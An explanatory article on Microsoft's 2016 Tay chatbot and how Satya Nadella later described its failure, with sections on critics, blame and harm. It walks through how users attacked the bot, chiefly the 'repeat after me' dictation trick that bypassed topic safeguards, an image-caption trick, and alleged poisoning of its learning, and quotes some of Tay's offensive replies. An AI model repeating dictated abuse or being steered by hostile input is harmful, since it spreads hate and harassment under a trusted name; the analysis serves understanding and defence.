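# Satya Nadella on the failure of Microsoft's Tay chatbot

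## What happened to Tay in March 2016?

Microsoft launched Tay, an English-language chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to improve by talking with them. Within hours users got it to post racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft shut it down about 16 hours after launch. Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, later presented the episode as a lesson in managing people whose work fails in public and in designing AI that withstands abuse. The value of that lesson depends on what failed, which Microsoft never described in detail.

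### The bot and its Chinese predecessor

Microsoft's Technology and Research group and its Bing search engine team built Tay. On the bot's website, quoted by the online encyclopaedia Know Your Meme, they described it as research on "conversational understanding" and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. People could reach Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) described the persona as a flippant 19-year-old, and the bot wrote in slang and emoji.

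Tay changed its behaviour in response to the people who used it. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) explained that engineers first trained it on anonymised public data and some material by professional comedians to give it a basic grasp of language. After release, it would find patterns in its conversations and imitate them in later ones. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would also record its exchanges with each user to tailor its replies to that person. A remark to Tay could therefore, in principle, affect what it wrote to the same user, to everyone else, or both. Microsoft did not publish how quickly this happened, or what checks stood between a user's message and the bot's later output.

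The company had reason to expect a friendly reception. In 2014 it had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a 2015 New York Times report that millions of young Chinese exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day, often after heartbreak or the loss of a job. Peter Lee, the corporate vice president in charge of Microsoft Research, said it had about 40 million users. He later wrote that this success had made the company wonder whether such a bot would captivate people as much in a very different culture.

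XiaoIce was a weaker precedent than those numbers suggested. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, pointed out that XiaoIce had learned its language from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to feed it abuse. Its years without trouble in China were therefore poor evidence of how the design would perform on Twitter. But censorship can't be the whole explanation. BuzzFeed News, in *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, noted that Microsoft had also released a similar bot in Japan and had not seen similar problems there. Japan has no comparable controls on online speech.

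### From launch to shutdown

Tay posted its first message, a version of "Hello World" with an emoji, at 8:14 a.m. on Wednesday 23 March. IEEE Spectrum describes banter and lame jokes at first, with the first highly offensive posts after "only a few hours". Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas teaching case, says the abuse started almost immediately. Nobody has published a post-by-post record that would show which account is right.

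Within a few hours of the launch, according to IEEE Spectrum, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users of a sister board, 8chan, also took part. According to BuzzFeed News, the effort snowballed as other people on Twitter saw that they could get the bot to post almost anything and tried it themselves.

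The Verge, in *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), counted more than 96,000 tweets from Tay's account, an average of about 100 a minute over 16 hours. Tay's team included an editorial staff, but no staff could have read posts at that rate before they went out.

The account signed off just past midnight with the post "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". That was almost exactly 16 hours after its first post, which matches the figure most reports give. Some reports use Microsoft's looser phrase, "within 24 hours".

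Microsoft also deleted many of the worst tweets. Ethics Unwrapped says the company tried this first and shut Tay down when it proved insufficient. Reports from the time suggest that the deletions journalists saw came after the shutdown. The Verge wrote that the company began cleaning up the timeline on the morning of 24 March, when Tay had already signed off. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that one offensive reply disappeared that same morning while its reporter was writing about it. Microsoft may have removed others during the night.

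Microsoft's public explanation changed over these two days. In its first statement on 24 March, quoted by Ingram (2016) in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, the company said that Tay was a machine learning project, that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns", and that Microsoft was making adjustments. In a second statement, which appears in NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), it blamed a "coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". By 25 March, the company was describing an attack that had exploited a vulnerability. Tay's learning and a specific vulnerability could both have caused the problem, but Microsoft did not explain how the two were related.

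### How the offensive text came out

The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied from users. A user would tell Tay to "repeat after me" and type a sentence, and the bot would post it under its own name. BuzzFeed News followed one user who first tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay in ordinary conversation. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then tried the "repeat after me" game, which worked. It looks as if Tay had some protection on sensitive subjects that the repeat function bypassed.

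Users exploited a picture feature in the same way. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and post a message over it, and users sent it photographs of Hitler.

Tay also posted offensive replies that nobody had dictated. Most outlets picked up an example from an unremarkable conversation. A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Sometimes the bot agreed with whoever was talking to it. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, noted that Tay called feminism a cancer in reply to a user who had just said the same. Yet The Verge also found that the account had posted "i love feminism now" within the same 15 hours, and concluded that Tay's posts had no coherent ideology behind them.

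Both dictated and undictated posts are well documented, but the source of the undictated ones is an inference. The usual account is that Tay absorbed abuse from its users during the day and then reproduced it. IEEE Spectrum states this as fact, and so does a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that Microsoft helped to produce. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a guide for security analysts that the company had drawn up with the research organisation MITRE and others. The matrix's *Case Studies Page* lists the incident as "Tay Poisoning". Poisoning means feeding a learning system bad examples so that its later output changes, and the entry says that users did this to Tay's training data.

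The entry's only sources are Lee's blog post of 25 March and the IEEE Spectrum article, so it adds no new evidence to confirm the account, even though it comes from Microsoft's side. Poisoning also isn't needed to explain the Gervais reply. Tay's original training data was public text too, and a program that stitches together phrases from such text can produce an offensive sentence without anyone having taught it one that afternoon. An outsider would need to know how Tay worked to tell which explanation is right, and Microsoft declined to discuss the algorithm with NPR.

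The security blog post *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) argued that Tay's offensive tweets had almost nothing to do with learning. After going through tens of thousands of Tay's tweets, the blogger reported that users had almost always dictated the objectionable ones by telling the bot to repeat them. People then cropped the instruction out of their screenshots, so that the bot seemed to be speaking for itself. The post also cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student at George Mason University, who concluded from Tay's behaviour that it ran partly on ALICE, an open-source, rule-based chatbot library, or on something similar. On this reading, the repeat function was a leftover rule that proper quality testing would have caught.

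The flyingpenguin post's point about dictation is strong because it fits what The Verge and BuzzFeed News found independently. Its other claims are weaker. By the post's own description, its examples were a small, non-random sample, and nobody outside Microsoft could confirm what code Tay ran on. The post dismisses the Gervais reply as one of a couple of illogical sequences, which is fair about how few there were but doesn't explain where the reply came from. Many people were certain of their own explanations that week. The safest reading is that dictation produced a large share of the worst posts, perhaps most of them, and that learning during the day may have produced some of the others.

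Reporters also disagreed about whether Tay had any filters. NPR and Ingram both wrote that it apparently had none for specific offensive terms, but sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had some, for vulgarity and the like. Tay's behaviour partly supports the sources' account. When users brought up Gamergate, an online controversy over sexism in video games that involved heavy harassment of women, Tay began sending nearly identical replies saying that Gamergate was bad and all genders were equal. The Washington Post took these as a sign that the team had stepped in during the day, while Thomas thought Microsoft had written rules to thwart trolls. Either way, Microsoft had considered at least one kind of provocation, but the protection was patchy.

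### The apology

On Friday 25 March, Lee wrote on Microsoft's official blog that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and that the tweets did not represent Microsoft or the way it had designed Tay.

Lee then defended the team's preparation. He wrote that the team had built in filtering and, in a passage The Washington Post quotes, that it had stress-tested Tay in varied settings to make talking to it "a positive experience". That phrase describes testing whether the bot is pleasant to talk to, not having people try to break it. Lee also said the team had prepared for many types of abuse, but the reports of his post don't describe them or explain how anyone had tested against them.

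Lee attributed the failure to a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability in Tay within its first 24 hours online. He said Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not say what the oversight was, as Vanian, The Washington Post and the BBC, in *Tay*, all noted. The repeat function is the obvious candidate, since it fits the words "specific attack" better than a general tendency to learn from abusive users does. That identification comes from outsiders, not from Lee's post.

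Lee wrote that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." The statement was generous in tone but fairly narrow, since Microsoft accepted responsibility only for failing to foresee one attack. Lee did not concede that putting a bot of this kind on Twitter had been a mistake, as several critics were already saying. More generally, he argued that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", so the challenges were as much social as technical, and that the company could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes.

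Finally, he said Microsoft would bring Tay back only once it was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values". He gave no date and no test by which outsiders could judge whether the company had met this condition.

### The accidental return

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online five days later, on 30 March. The account posted a few messages about smoking cannabis and then got stuck in a loop, telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. Each of these posts mentioned Tay's own username, so they appeared in the feeds of its more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took the bot offline again, made the account private and explained that Tay had gone live during testing.

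This time the cause was an ordinary mistake in handling a test version, not an exploit by trolls. It came at an awkward time, a few hours before Nadella was due to present Microsoft's plans for bots at Build 2016, the company's developer conference. Tay never returned to the public, and Microsoft released a successor, Zo, in December 2016.

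## What did Nadella say about Tay, and where did he say it?

Nadella spoke about Tay at least four times in the eighteen months after the shutdown: in a conference keynote in March 2016, in an interview with Quartz that September, in a USA Today profile in February 2017 and at the London launch of his book Hit Refresh in September 2017. The story probably isn't in the book itself, though people often cite it as the source.

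### Build 2016

On 30 March 2016, a week after Tay's launch, Nadella gave the opening keynote at Build 2016 in San Francisco. He brought up Tay while presenting "Conversation as a Platform", Microsoft's plan for people to operate computers by talking to them, with bots replacing apps. Before showing any bots, he set out his principles for AI. It should augment human abilities rather than compete with people. It should also be trustworthy, with privacy and security protections built in, and inclusive, so that more people could use it. Still without mentioning Tay, he added that Microsoft wanted technology that "gets the best of humanity, not the worst". Fortune (2016) reported that the developers in the hall laughed at this line.

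A moment later, Nadella turned to Tay. "Also, we use this approach when we get it wrong," he said, according to Microsoft's transcript of the keynote, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016). He said the company had "quickly realized that it was not up to this mark" and was "back to the drawing board". It would keep running XiaoIce in China and a similar bot, Rina, in Japan, and try to learn why social bots worked differently there.

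Reporters in the hall heard slightly different words. Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards* has "not up to these marks", the version people usually quote. Fortune has "not up to the market", which looks like a mishearing. Whether Nadella said "this mark" or "these marks", he was measuring Tay against the principles he had just listed. "Market" would instead mean that Tay was a product that wasn't ready for sale.

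The transcript has errors too. It gives the last principle as "inclusive and impactful", while Business Insider and Windows Central's *Microsoft talks up 'conversations as a platform' at Build 2016* (2016) both have "inclusive and respectful". Windows Central lists the principles by number, as if copied from a slide. The transcript also has a presenter talking about her "Skype task" where she almost certainly said "Skype chat". "Respectful" is very likely right, and the difference matters because a bot that posts racist abuse violates that principle more plainly than any other on the list.

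GamesBeat's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella dances around controversies, but doesn’t challenge any head on* noted that Nadella mentioned Tay only briefly and did not apologise again, five days after Lee's apology. He also said nothing in this passage about Tay's accidental return a few hours earlier. His account was a little flattering, because he presented Tay as a case in which Microsoft's principles had helped the company spot its own mistake, although Twitter users and journalists had spent a day pointing it out.

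### The Quartz interview

Nadella gave his fullest answer about Tay on 26 September 2016, just after another keynote on AI. Quartz published the conversation as questions and answers, so it quotes him at length rather than in excerpts chosen by a reporter. The interviewer asked when securing AI against attacks would become more of an issue. Nadella replied that it already was one, and brought up Tay himself.

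Nadella said one of his "biggest learnings" from Tay was the need to build AI that is "resilient to attacks". He compared the problem to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic from many machines until it stops working. Engineers already build software to survive that. They now also had to prepare for what he called a "corpus attack" (another name for data poisoning), an attempt to "pollute" the corpus, or body of text, from which language software learns.

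Nadella's answer is more specific than anything in Lee's apology, and it is the closest he came to a technical diagnosis. But it doesn't cover the "repeat after me" posts. Users could dictate those without polluting the training data, because Tay's designers let it repeat what it was told. A team that learned only about the corpus attack from Tay would guard its training data but might well leave the repeat function in place.

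Nadella also said that Microsoft "didn't face the same thing in China", and attributed this to a difference in social conversation. He did not mention Chinese censorship.

He then defended the decision to release Tay. He said it was a prototype, "a research project, not a product effort", and that Microsoft had never expected it to be perfect in the way it would expect a Windows 10 launch to be. He complained that the media no longer distinguished between a prototype and a released product, but conceded that a company that experiments in public can't expect the public to ignore it. He also said that "on some level it was a shock."

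The prototype defence explains why Tay was unpolished, but it does less to explain why Microsoft tested it on the whole of Twitter. Nadella seems to have seen this, because he went on to ask what quality assurance means for software that learns, and whether a company should launch such a bot on a "public corpus" or start it on a different one "and watch". This is the most practical remark in any of his statements on Tay, and it concerns Microsoft's own decision to launch as well as the attackers' behaviour.

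Earlier in the same interview, Quartz asked Nadella what concrete steps had followed his calls that year for transparent and accountable machines. He answered that he was laying out principles for Microsoft's developers and did not want to "keep a score card". If a Microsoft image-recognition service turned out to be biased, he said, the company should answer for it as it does for bugs, because human engineers set the parameters within which AI works. So by accountability he meant taking responsibility for a fault and fixing it once somebody had found it. He offered no way for outsiders to measure how well Microsoft was doing.

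### The Tay email and its retellings

After the shutdown, Nadella also emailed the team that had built Tay. The public learned of this about eleven months later, when he shared part of the email with USA Today for a profile published in February 2017. Bariso quoted the main lines soon afterwards in *Microsoft's CEO Sent an Extraordinary Email to Employees*, "Keep pushing, and know that I am with you" and "(The) key is to keep learning and improving." Nadella also told staff to take the criticism in the right spirit and to have "deep empathy for anyone hurt by Tay".

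In the interview, he explained why he had written in that tone. He said it was critical for leaders not to "freak people out", but to "give them air cover ...". He argued that people who act out of fear find it hard or impossible to innovate.

The quotations seem reliable, though Nadella chose which part of the email to share for a profile of himself. They are good evidence of what he told the team but weak evidence of how Microsoft treated the team's members afterwards, because he is not neutral on that subject.

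Two phrases repeated in accounts of the story are the USA Today reporter's, not Nadella's. One is "hackers", although nobody is known to have broken into Microsoft's systems. The other is "heads surely would have rolled", the reporter's guess about what a different sort of boss would have done, which makes Nadella's leniency look more striking.

Bariso's piece, a version of a column for the business magazine Inc., presented the email as an example of good leadership. Bariso quoted the two encouraging sentences as one short message, joined by an ellipsis, then mostly paraphrased the passage about criticism and the people Tay had hurt. Bariso drew three lessons from the email: staff need to know that their leader has "got their back", criticism is a gift, and empathy is a practical skill that improves one's work.

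Jobs & Hire's *Microsoft CEO Sent A Remarkable Email To Employees After An Epic Failure* (2017) retold the story on 26 February, citing both USA Today and Inc. It kept the shortened email and the claim about hackers, who in this version had "manipulated Tay and turned him into a racist". It left out the "air cover" remark and Nadella's reason for protecting the team, which was that they still had a problem to solve.

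Neither retelling covers whether the team solved the problem. The story works as a parable because a reader can admire the email without knowing what the team had got wrong or what it did next. Nadella had asked his staff to think about the people who received the abuse, but Bariso's lesson is that empathy builds loyalty and trust, which mostly benefits the person who has it.

### The London launch of Hit Refresh

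*Hit Refresh* came out on 26 September 2017, and Nadella was in London that week to promote it. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on why empathy is essential for technology innovation* dates the launch question-and-answer session to Friday 29 September. Microsoft's own write-up describes two events, one in Westminster and one at Lord's Cricket Ground.

*Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*, Shepherd's article for the trade site IT Pro, reported Nadella's remarks at the launch. Discussing what happens if a company creates an AI that gets out of hand, Nadella said, "As designers of AI, it's our responsibility." He said Tay had "really influenced our design principles" and had taught him that "we have to take accountability". Above all, Microsoft needed to be able to "foresee these attacks". But the broader goal of having AI behave properly was also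 "our accountability", and the company was working on how to test for that.

Nadella went further here than Lee had in his narrow apology. He treated foresight as an ongoing duty and held the company responsible for the AI's behaviour whether or not anyone is attacking it. He still gave no details of the testing.

Microsoft's write-up quotes Nadella as saying, "We need to take accountability for the AI we create." It doesn't mention Tay, although by Nadella's own account the chatbot's failure helped to produce this principle.

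Nadella is also reported to have said that week that Tay "has had a great influence on how Microsoft is approaching AI". The line comes from a report by Charlie Moloney on the site Access AI, dated 29 September 2017, and is probably the reporter's summary. In every other quotation about Tay, Nadella uses "we" and "our" for Microsoft, and a chief executive would be unlikely to describe how "Microsoft is approaching AI" as though from outside. Shepherd's direct quotation, that the episode had "really influenced our design principles", makes much the same point and is safer to use.

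Reporters sometimes took remarks that didn't name Tay as references to it. At a later Microsoft event in London, Nadella said that "the corpus of human data is full of biases" and that developers needed tools to remove them. ITPro's *Satya Nadella* took this as a light reference to Tay. Perhaps it was, but he was describing a different problem. Ordinary text contains prejudice that nobody planted, and defences against trolls wouldn't remove it.

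### What Hit Refresh contains

The best evidence on the book is *Building tech as if people mattered*, a review in Founding Fuel by the Indian journalist N S Ramnath. Ramnath writes that Nadella doesn't talk about Tay in the book, then tells the story himself because he thinks it instructive. He had evidently noticed the omission, so his review is more useful evidence than one that simply didn't mention Tay.

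Three other reviews fit with this, since none of them mentions Tay. O'Brien (2017), writing for the Associated Press in *Satya Nadella aims to make Microsoft mighty*, went through the missteps that Nadella admits, including the purchase of Nokia's phone business, which he had opposed, and a company culture that he calls "sick". Day (2017), in *Microsoft's Nadella gives some glimpses behind the curtain in 'Hit Refresh'*, called the account "sanitized" and summarised its call for an ethical code for AI. Quartz's *With his new book, Satya Nadella takes control of the Microsoft narrative* found that the chapters on technology read more like keynote speeches. The omission is only weak evidence, because reviewers have limited space, but a chief executive's confession about a racist chatbot would have been an obvious thing to mention.

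The point still rests on one reviewer, Ramnath, who could have missed a passing mention and who reviewed the 2017 edition, not the updated 2019 paperback. The book has an index, so anyone with a copy can check quickly. Until someone does, no one should cite Hit Refresh as the source of the Tay story.

According to Ramnath, the book does have a story about a badly behaved Microsoft AI. One build of Cortana, the company's voice assistant, gave angry answers to certain questions. An employee with degrees in literature insisted that its responses be consistently "calm, cool, and collected". Ramnath concludes that technology reflects the values of the people who make it. Tay could illustrate the same point, but the Cortana story is much more comfortable for Microsoft to tell, because an employee noticed the fault and there is no sign that it harmed anyone outside the company.

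Hit Refresh also describes an email Nadella sent after a public failure of his own. Answering a question at an event in October 2014, he advised women not to ask for pay rises but to have faith that the system would reward them. Hours later he emailed everyone at Microsoft, saying he had answered the question completely wrong, and a few days later he apologised to staff in person.

Readers who thought Tay was in the book could easily have confused the book, a year later, with what Nadella wrote and said elsewhere. The book contains an AI that misbehaved, an email after an embarrassment, much about empathy and learning, and the principle that AI should be inclusive and respectful. The Tay email has the same themes, and Nadella talked about Tay at the book's launch.

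Coverage of the book tour made it easier to confuse what Nadella wrote with what he said. TechCentral's *Microsoft's Nadella on his new book, Hit Refresh* (2017) opens with a view on AI that Nadella "writes in his new book" and supports it with a quotation from an interview. The reporting is accurate, but readers have to look closely to tell the two apart. Shepherd's article likewise names *Hit Refresh* just before giving Nadella's spoken remarks. The book can't be the original source of the email, at least, because USA Today had published the email seven months earlier.

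### Two lessons, for two audiences

Nadella drew one lesson from Tay about managing people. When a team fails in public, its leader should protect it from panic so that it can fix what went wrong. He made this point in the email and in the USA Today interview. The lesson would apply equally to a failed phone or a bad advertisement.

His other lesson, about design, appears in the remaining three statements and changed over time. At Build he said only that Tay had fallen short of Microsoft's principles. Six months later he talked about resistance to attack and where to launch a bot first. By the London launch he wanted Microsoft to foresee attacks, test for them and answer for how its AI behaves.

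The two are compatible if the company accepts the blame it shields its engineers from. But if nobody outside can see what the company fixed, "air cover" can shield the failure from scrutiny as well as the team. A leader's kindness or harshness doesn't determine whether a flaw gets fixed, so the email is not evidence that Microsoft learned to build safer bots. Judging that requires looking at the bots it built next.

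## How does Nadella's account compare with what reporters and critics said?

Nadella told Quartz that what happened to Tay was "on some level" a shock, and a year later he said Microsoft had to be able to foresee such attacks. Many who wrote about Tay in its first week thought anyone who knew Twitter could have foreseen the attack on Tay. They agreed less about whom to blame, and few of them said much about the people Tay had insulted.

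### Was the abuse foreseeable?

Azeem Azhar, a technology entrepreneur who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the most widely repeated list of what Microsoft should have done. In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, he said the company could have blocked certain terms, narrowed the range of Tay's replies, or had people moderate the bot for the first few days, even if that slowed it down. He said users were always going to push Tay to extremes, and "any product manager knows that".

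Azhar said this after Tay had failed, and most failures look obvious in hindsight, so what people knew beforehand is better evidence. He pointed out that pranksters had been hijacking online votes for nearly two decades. Ingram cited a closer precedent from 2015, the year before Tay, when Coca-Cola launched a Twitter bot that retweeted messages from fans and Gawker Media got it to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*. This was almost the same as the "repeat after me" trick that users played on Tay.

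Hobbyists who built Twitter bots had also faced the problem. Boing Boing (2016) summarised interviews that the journalist Sarah Jeong had done with several of them for the technology site Motherboard. One was Rob Dubbin, who made Olivia Taters, a bot with a teenage persona much like Tay's. The bot replied only to its followers, who had thereby agreed to hear from a robot. Dubbin filtered its language, adjusted the filter whenever the bot got around it, and deleted offensive posts by hand. He was astonished that Microsoft had let a bot post at Tay's rate without expecting to regret it.

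These precautions would have prevented some of Tay's offensive posts, but not all of them. NPR wrote that developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", and a list like that would have stopped the Ricky Gervais reply. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) describes a user who asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened. Tay answered, "It was made up", with a clapping emoji. None of those words would be on such a list, so a filter would have had to check the question too.

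In Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran a picture-painting Twitter bot, said that no finite list of banned words would solve the problem and that a list of permitted replies would defeat the purpose of a bot, though he thought Microsoft had been naive. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argued in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that the obvious fixes missed the root of the problem, which was that Tay didn't understand what it was saying. He wanted to give it just enough knowledge to notice when a user was playing with it.

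Moderation by hand doesn't depend on a word list, but it was impossible at Tay's rate of posting, so Azhar's advice amounts to launching a much slower or smaller Tay. Nadella expressed a similar view in the Quartz interview, where he said that an AI system should pass a decision to a person when it is unsure. He called this "the art form of an AI product". He was talking about customer service, though, and the method works only if the software can detect that something is wrong. Repeating a dictated sentence involves no uncertainty that would make a bot pass the decision to a person.

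Microsoft answered the charge of carelessness in Lee's apology, which said the company had filtered and stress-tested Tay. Ethics Unwrapped also quotes a claim that the team had run "extensive user studies with diverse user groups". Outsiders can check very little of this. Caroline Sinders, who tested and designed chatbot software for a living, looked at Tay's replies the day after the launch. In *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016), she reported that Tay had prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold, but she found none for Gamergate, rape or domestic violence.

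Her observation supports Lee's claim that some preparation took place. It is also compatible with Ingram's report that Tay apparently had no automated filters on specific terms, since preparing an answer on one topic is different from blocking a list of words. Nobody outside Microsoft can say who took part in the user studies or whether anyone in them tried to make Tay misbehave, and even a diverse group of testers may not include anyone hostile.

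The game developer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, wrote on Twitter that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. Her criticism is more useful than a list of filters because designers can ask that question before they know which filters they need.

Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* says that the team behind Microsoft's XiaoIce chatbot had screened out objectionable material and paid attention to Chinese taboos. If so, Microsoft already knew that a social bot needs protections suited to the country where it operates.

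The critics are right that the general danger was plain, because Microsoft could have expected strangers to try to corrupt Tay without knowing which function they would use. That was enough to justify a smaller launch. Lee admitted only to missing a "specific attack", which may well be what surprised the team. Nadella's talk of learning to foresee attacks makes the missing skill sound more specialised than it was.

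### Who was responsible?

Most of the memorable headlines, including those in The Verge, The Washington Post and BuzzFeed News, described Tay's failure as something Twitter, trolls or the internet did. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* went further and said that Tay's racism was not a product of Microsoft or of Tay itself. The New York Times headline instead made the bot the subject, saying it "Quickly Became a Racist Jerk".

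The articles were often more careful than their headlines. The title of Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) seems to accuse the reader, but the article quotes Dennis Mortensen, the head of an AI start-up, on Microsoft's choices. Tay probably took in new text continuously, including its own conversations, and no human had the final say over its posts. Mortensen saw a reason for taking in new text, since a bot with a fixed store of text can't discuss today's news.

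Two commentators criticized the coverage for opposite reasons. Matt Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, thought the press had focused overwhelmingly on the people who talked to Tay and let its designers off lightly. Santa Clara University complained that many stories ignored the group that had deliberately polluted the bot and treated Tay as a reflection of how horrible people are in general. Both can be right, because a headline that blames "the internet" blames everyone online instead of the designers or the particular users who did the damage.

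Microsoft did single out those users, and called what they did "coordinated". Nadella likewise told Quartz that there had been "a concerted attack". Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, thought the company had mistaken a spontaneous prank for a plot. Posts on 4chan and 8chan show that some users organised, but the people who copied the trick afterwards didn't need to, and one user could have exploited the repeat function alone. Whether the attack was coordinated matters because a company looks less careless if an organised group caused the failure.

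In *Who's To Blame For Errant Algorithm?*, the philosopher Gunkel (2016) objected to both positions Microsoft took that week. He said the company first blamed its users and then took responsibility only for not anticipating the outcome, which left the hate speech itself as Tay's fault. He compared the apology to a parent's apology for a badly behaved daughter. He worried that people would come to accept "it was the computer's fault" as an explanation. Six months later, Nadella took a position closer to Gunkel's than to the apology's when he explicitly rejected that explanation and said that human engineers set the parameters within which AI works.

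Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, asked how the law ought to divide the blame when software learns bad behaviour from people. He had some sympathy for designers. Rules of politeness vary between cultures and situations, so nobody can program them all in advance, and a system that can't learn bad things may not learn good ones either. But he saw three problems with putting the blame mainly on the "teachers":

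- It may be impossible to trace where a system learned something.
- If the behaviour comes from thousands of small contributions, it seems unfair to hold any one contributor liable.
- People may teach a system something bad without meaning to, or without knowing that it is learning from them.

He expected the law to give developers some duty to guard their systems against corruption, but expected it to be hard to enforce because a company can keep how its software works secret.

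The problems Scherer describes apply to the posts Tay produced without dictation. They don't apply well to the "repeat after me" posts, because a particular user deliberately typed each of those sentences. That makes the user's blame clearer but doesn't reduce Microsoft's, because repeating text on command was a function of the bot, not something it learned from users.

### The argument about learning software

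*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017), a computer ethics paper, makes the most developed case for holding Microsoft responsible. The paper is about learning software, which it defines as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions.

The argument starts from ordinary software, which developers test against a specification and stop changing at release. When something goes wrong, somebody understands the code well enough to trace the error to its cause and fix it, so it is acceptable to let the public find the remaining bugs. Learning software keeps changing after release, and the neural networks it often uses are hard to interpret, even for the people who built them. So its developers can't be confident how it will behave, and may not be able to fix it quickly when it goes wrong.

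Miller and colleagues conclude from this that learning software always has the sort of vulnerability Lee described, and that its developers should expect it. Microsoft may not have foreseen this particular risk, but it should have expected that Tay might do something unforeseen. Not knowing what a program will do is no excuse for releasing it. In 2008, years before Tay's launch, the same researchers had written that such ignorance is itself an ethical lapse, shared by designers and whoever trains or deploys the software.

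The paper then sets out four duties for developers whose software learns from the public:

1. They should control the environment in which it first learns, so that good contributions count and malicious ones don't.
2. They should accept outside oversight, through better law and something like the review boards that approve university research on human subjects.
3. They should be unusually open about the system, and especially about what they don't know about it.
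4. They should test and filter more than they would for other software, and wait longer before exposing the public to it.

The second duty bears on Nadella's defence that Tay was "a research project, not a product effort". Research on people has its own rules, and Miller and colleagues think a university review board would probably have objected to Tay. They say a proper experiment would have used volunteers in a controlled setting. Nadella excused Tay's roughness by calling it research, but he also invited a stricter standard for its launch.

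The paper's weak point is its use of Tay as the example. It treats the episode as a result of learning, but users dictated many of the worst posts through a function that seems to have been programmed in advance. Microsoft fell short of the normal standard for software in allowing those posts, so judging them doesn't require a special standard.

The argument is also in some tension with the fourth duty. If the software will keep changing after release, tests before release can't reveal much about how it will behave a month later. They can show how quickly abuse corrupts it, which would have been well worth knowing. But the first duty, control over what the bot learns from and whom it talks to, would matter more. XiaoIce's record in its more controlled environment supports this reading.

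Miller and colleagues also criticise Microsoft's monitoring. They say human monitoring would have kept all of the offensive behaviour from the public, but that is true only if someone had approved each post before it appeared. They ask whether Microsoft took Tay down because it noticed the tweets or because other people complained. The question is a good one, because staff may have been watching while Tay stayed online. The Washington Post suspected that staff stepped in on Gamergate during the day, and this fits Sinders's finding that Tay had no prepared answer on the subject.

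Despite these faults, the main conclusion holds. Microsoft chose the bot's functions, its audience and how fast to launch it, and could have changed any of them. The users who fed Tay abuse are to blame for doing so, but that doesn't reduce Microsoft's share of the blame. Nadella said much the same in London, where Shepherd heard him call the good behaviour of AI "our accountability". His account differs from the paper's on the third duty, openness.

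### Who was harmed?

In his email, Nadella asked the Tay team to have "deep empathy for anyone hurt by Tay". He didn't name anyone who was hurt, but reporters named some of them. Tay called Quinn a "whore", and Quinn posted a screenshot, commenting that it had taken only hours "to ruin this bot for me". Harassers had been pursuing Quinn since the start of Gamergate, and Tay in effect gave them a Microsoft account that would join in. New America names a second target of that campaign, the feminist video game critic Anita Sarkeesian.

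Tay's other abuse targeted whole groups, including Jews, Black people, Mexicans and women. Nobody knows how many people it reached or how many received it directly as replies.

Much of the commentary treated the episode as comedy. Scherer called Tay's rise and fall the most entertaining AI news of the week, and he doubted that Quinn or Gervais would sue over tweets from a pretend teenager. Azhar said Twitter "seems harmless if offensive" and was more concerned about a similar failure in a hospital or on the stock market. He has a point about scale, since a bad medical decision can kill someone. But Tay is harder to see as harmless for someone it insulted by name in front of people who already wished them ill.

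In a passage from the Wired article that Stanford CIS reproduces, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, regretted that the responses appeared under Microsoft's name and seemed to come from Tay, not from the people it had learned them from. This made the insults worse. He suggested labelling where a bot's answers come from. Hammond similarly thought that naming the source of each newly learned "fact" would shame most attackers into stopping. That seems unlikely to work on 4chan users, but it would at least have shown Quinn whose words Tay was repeating.

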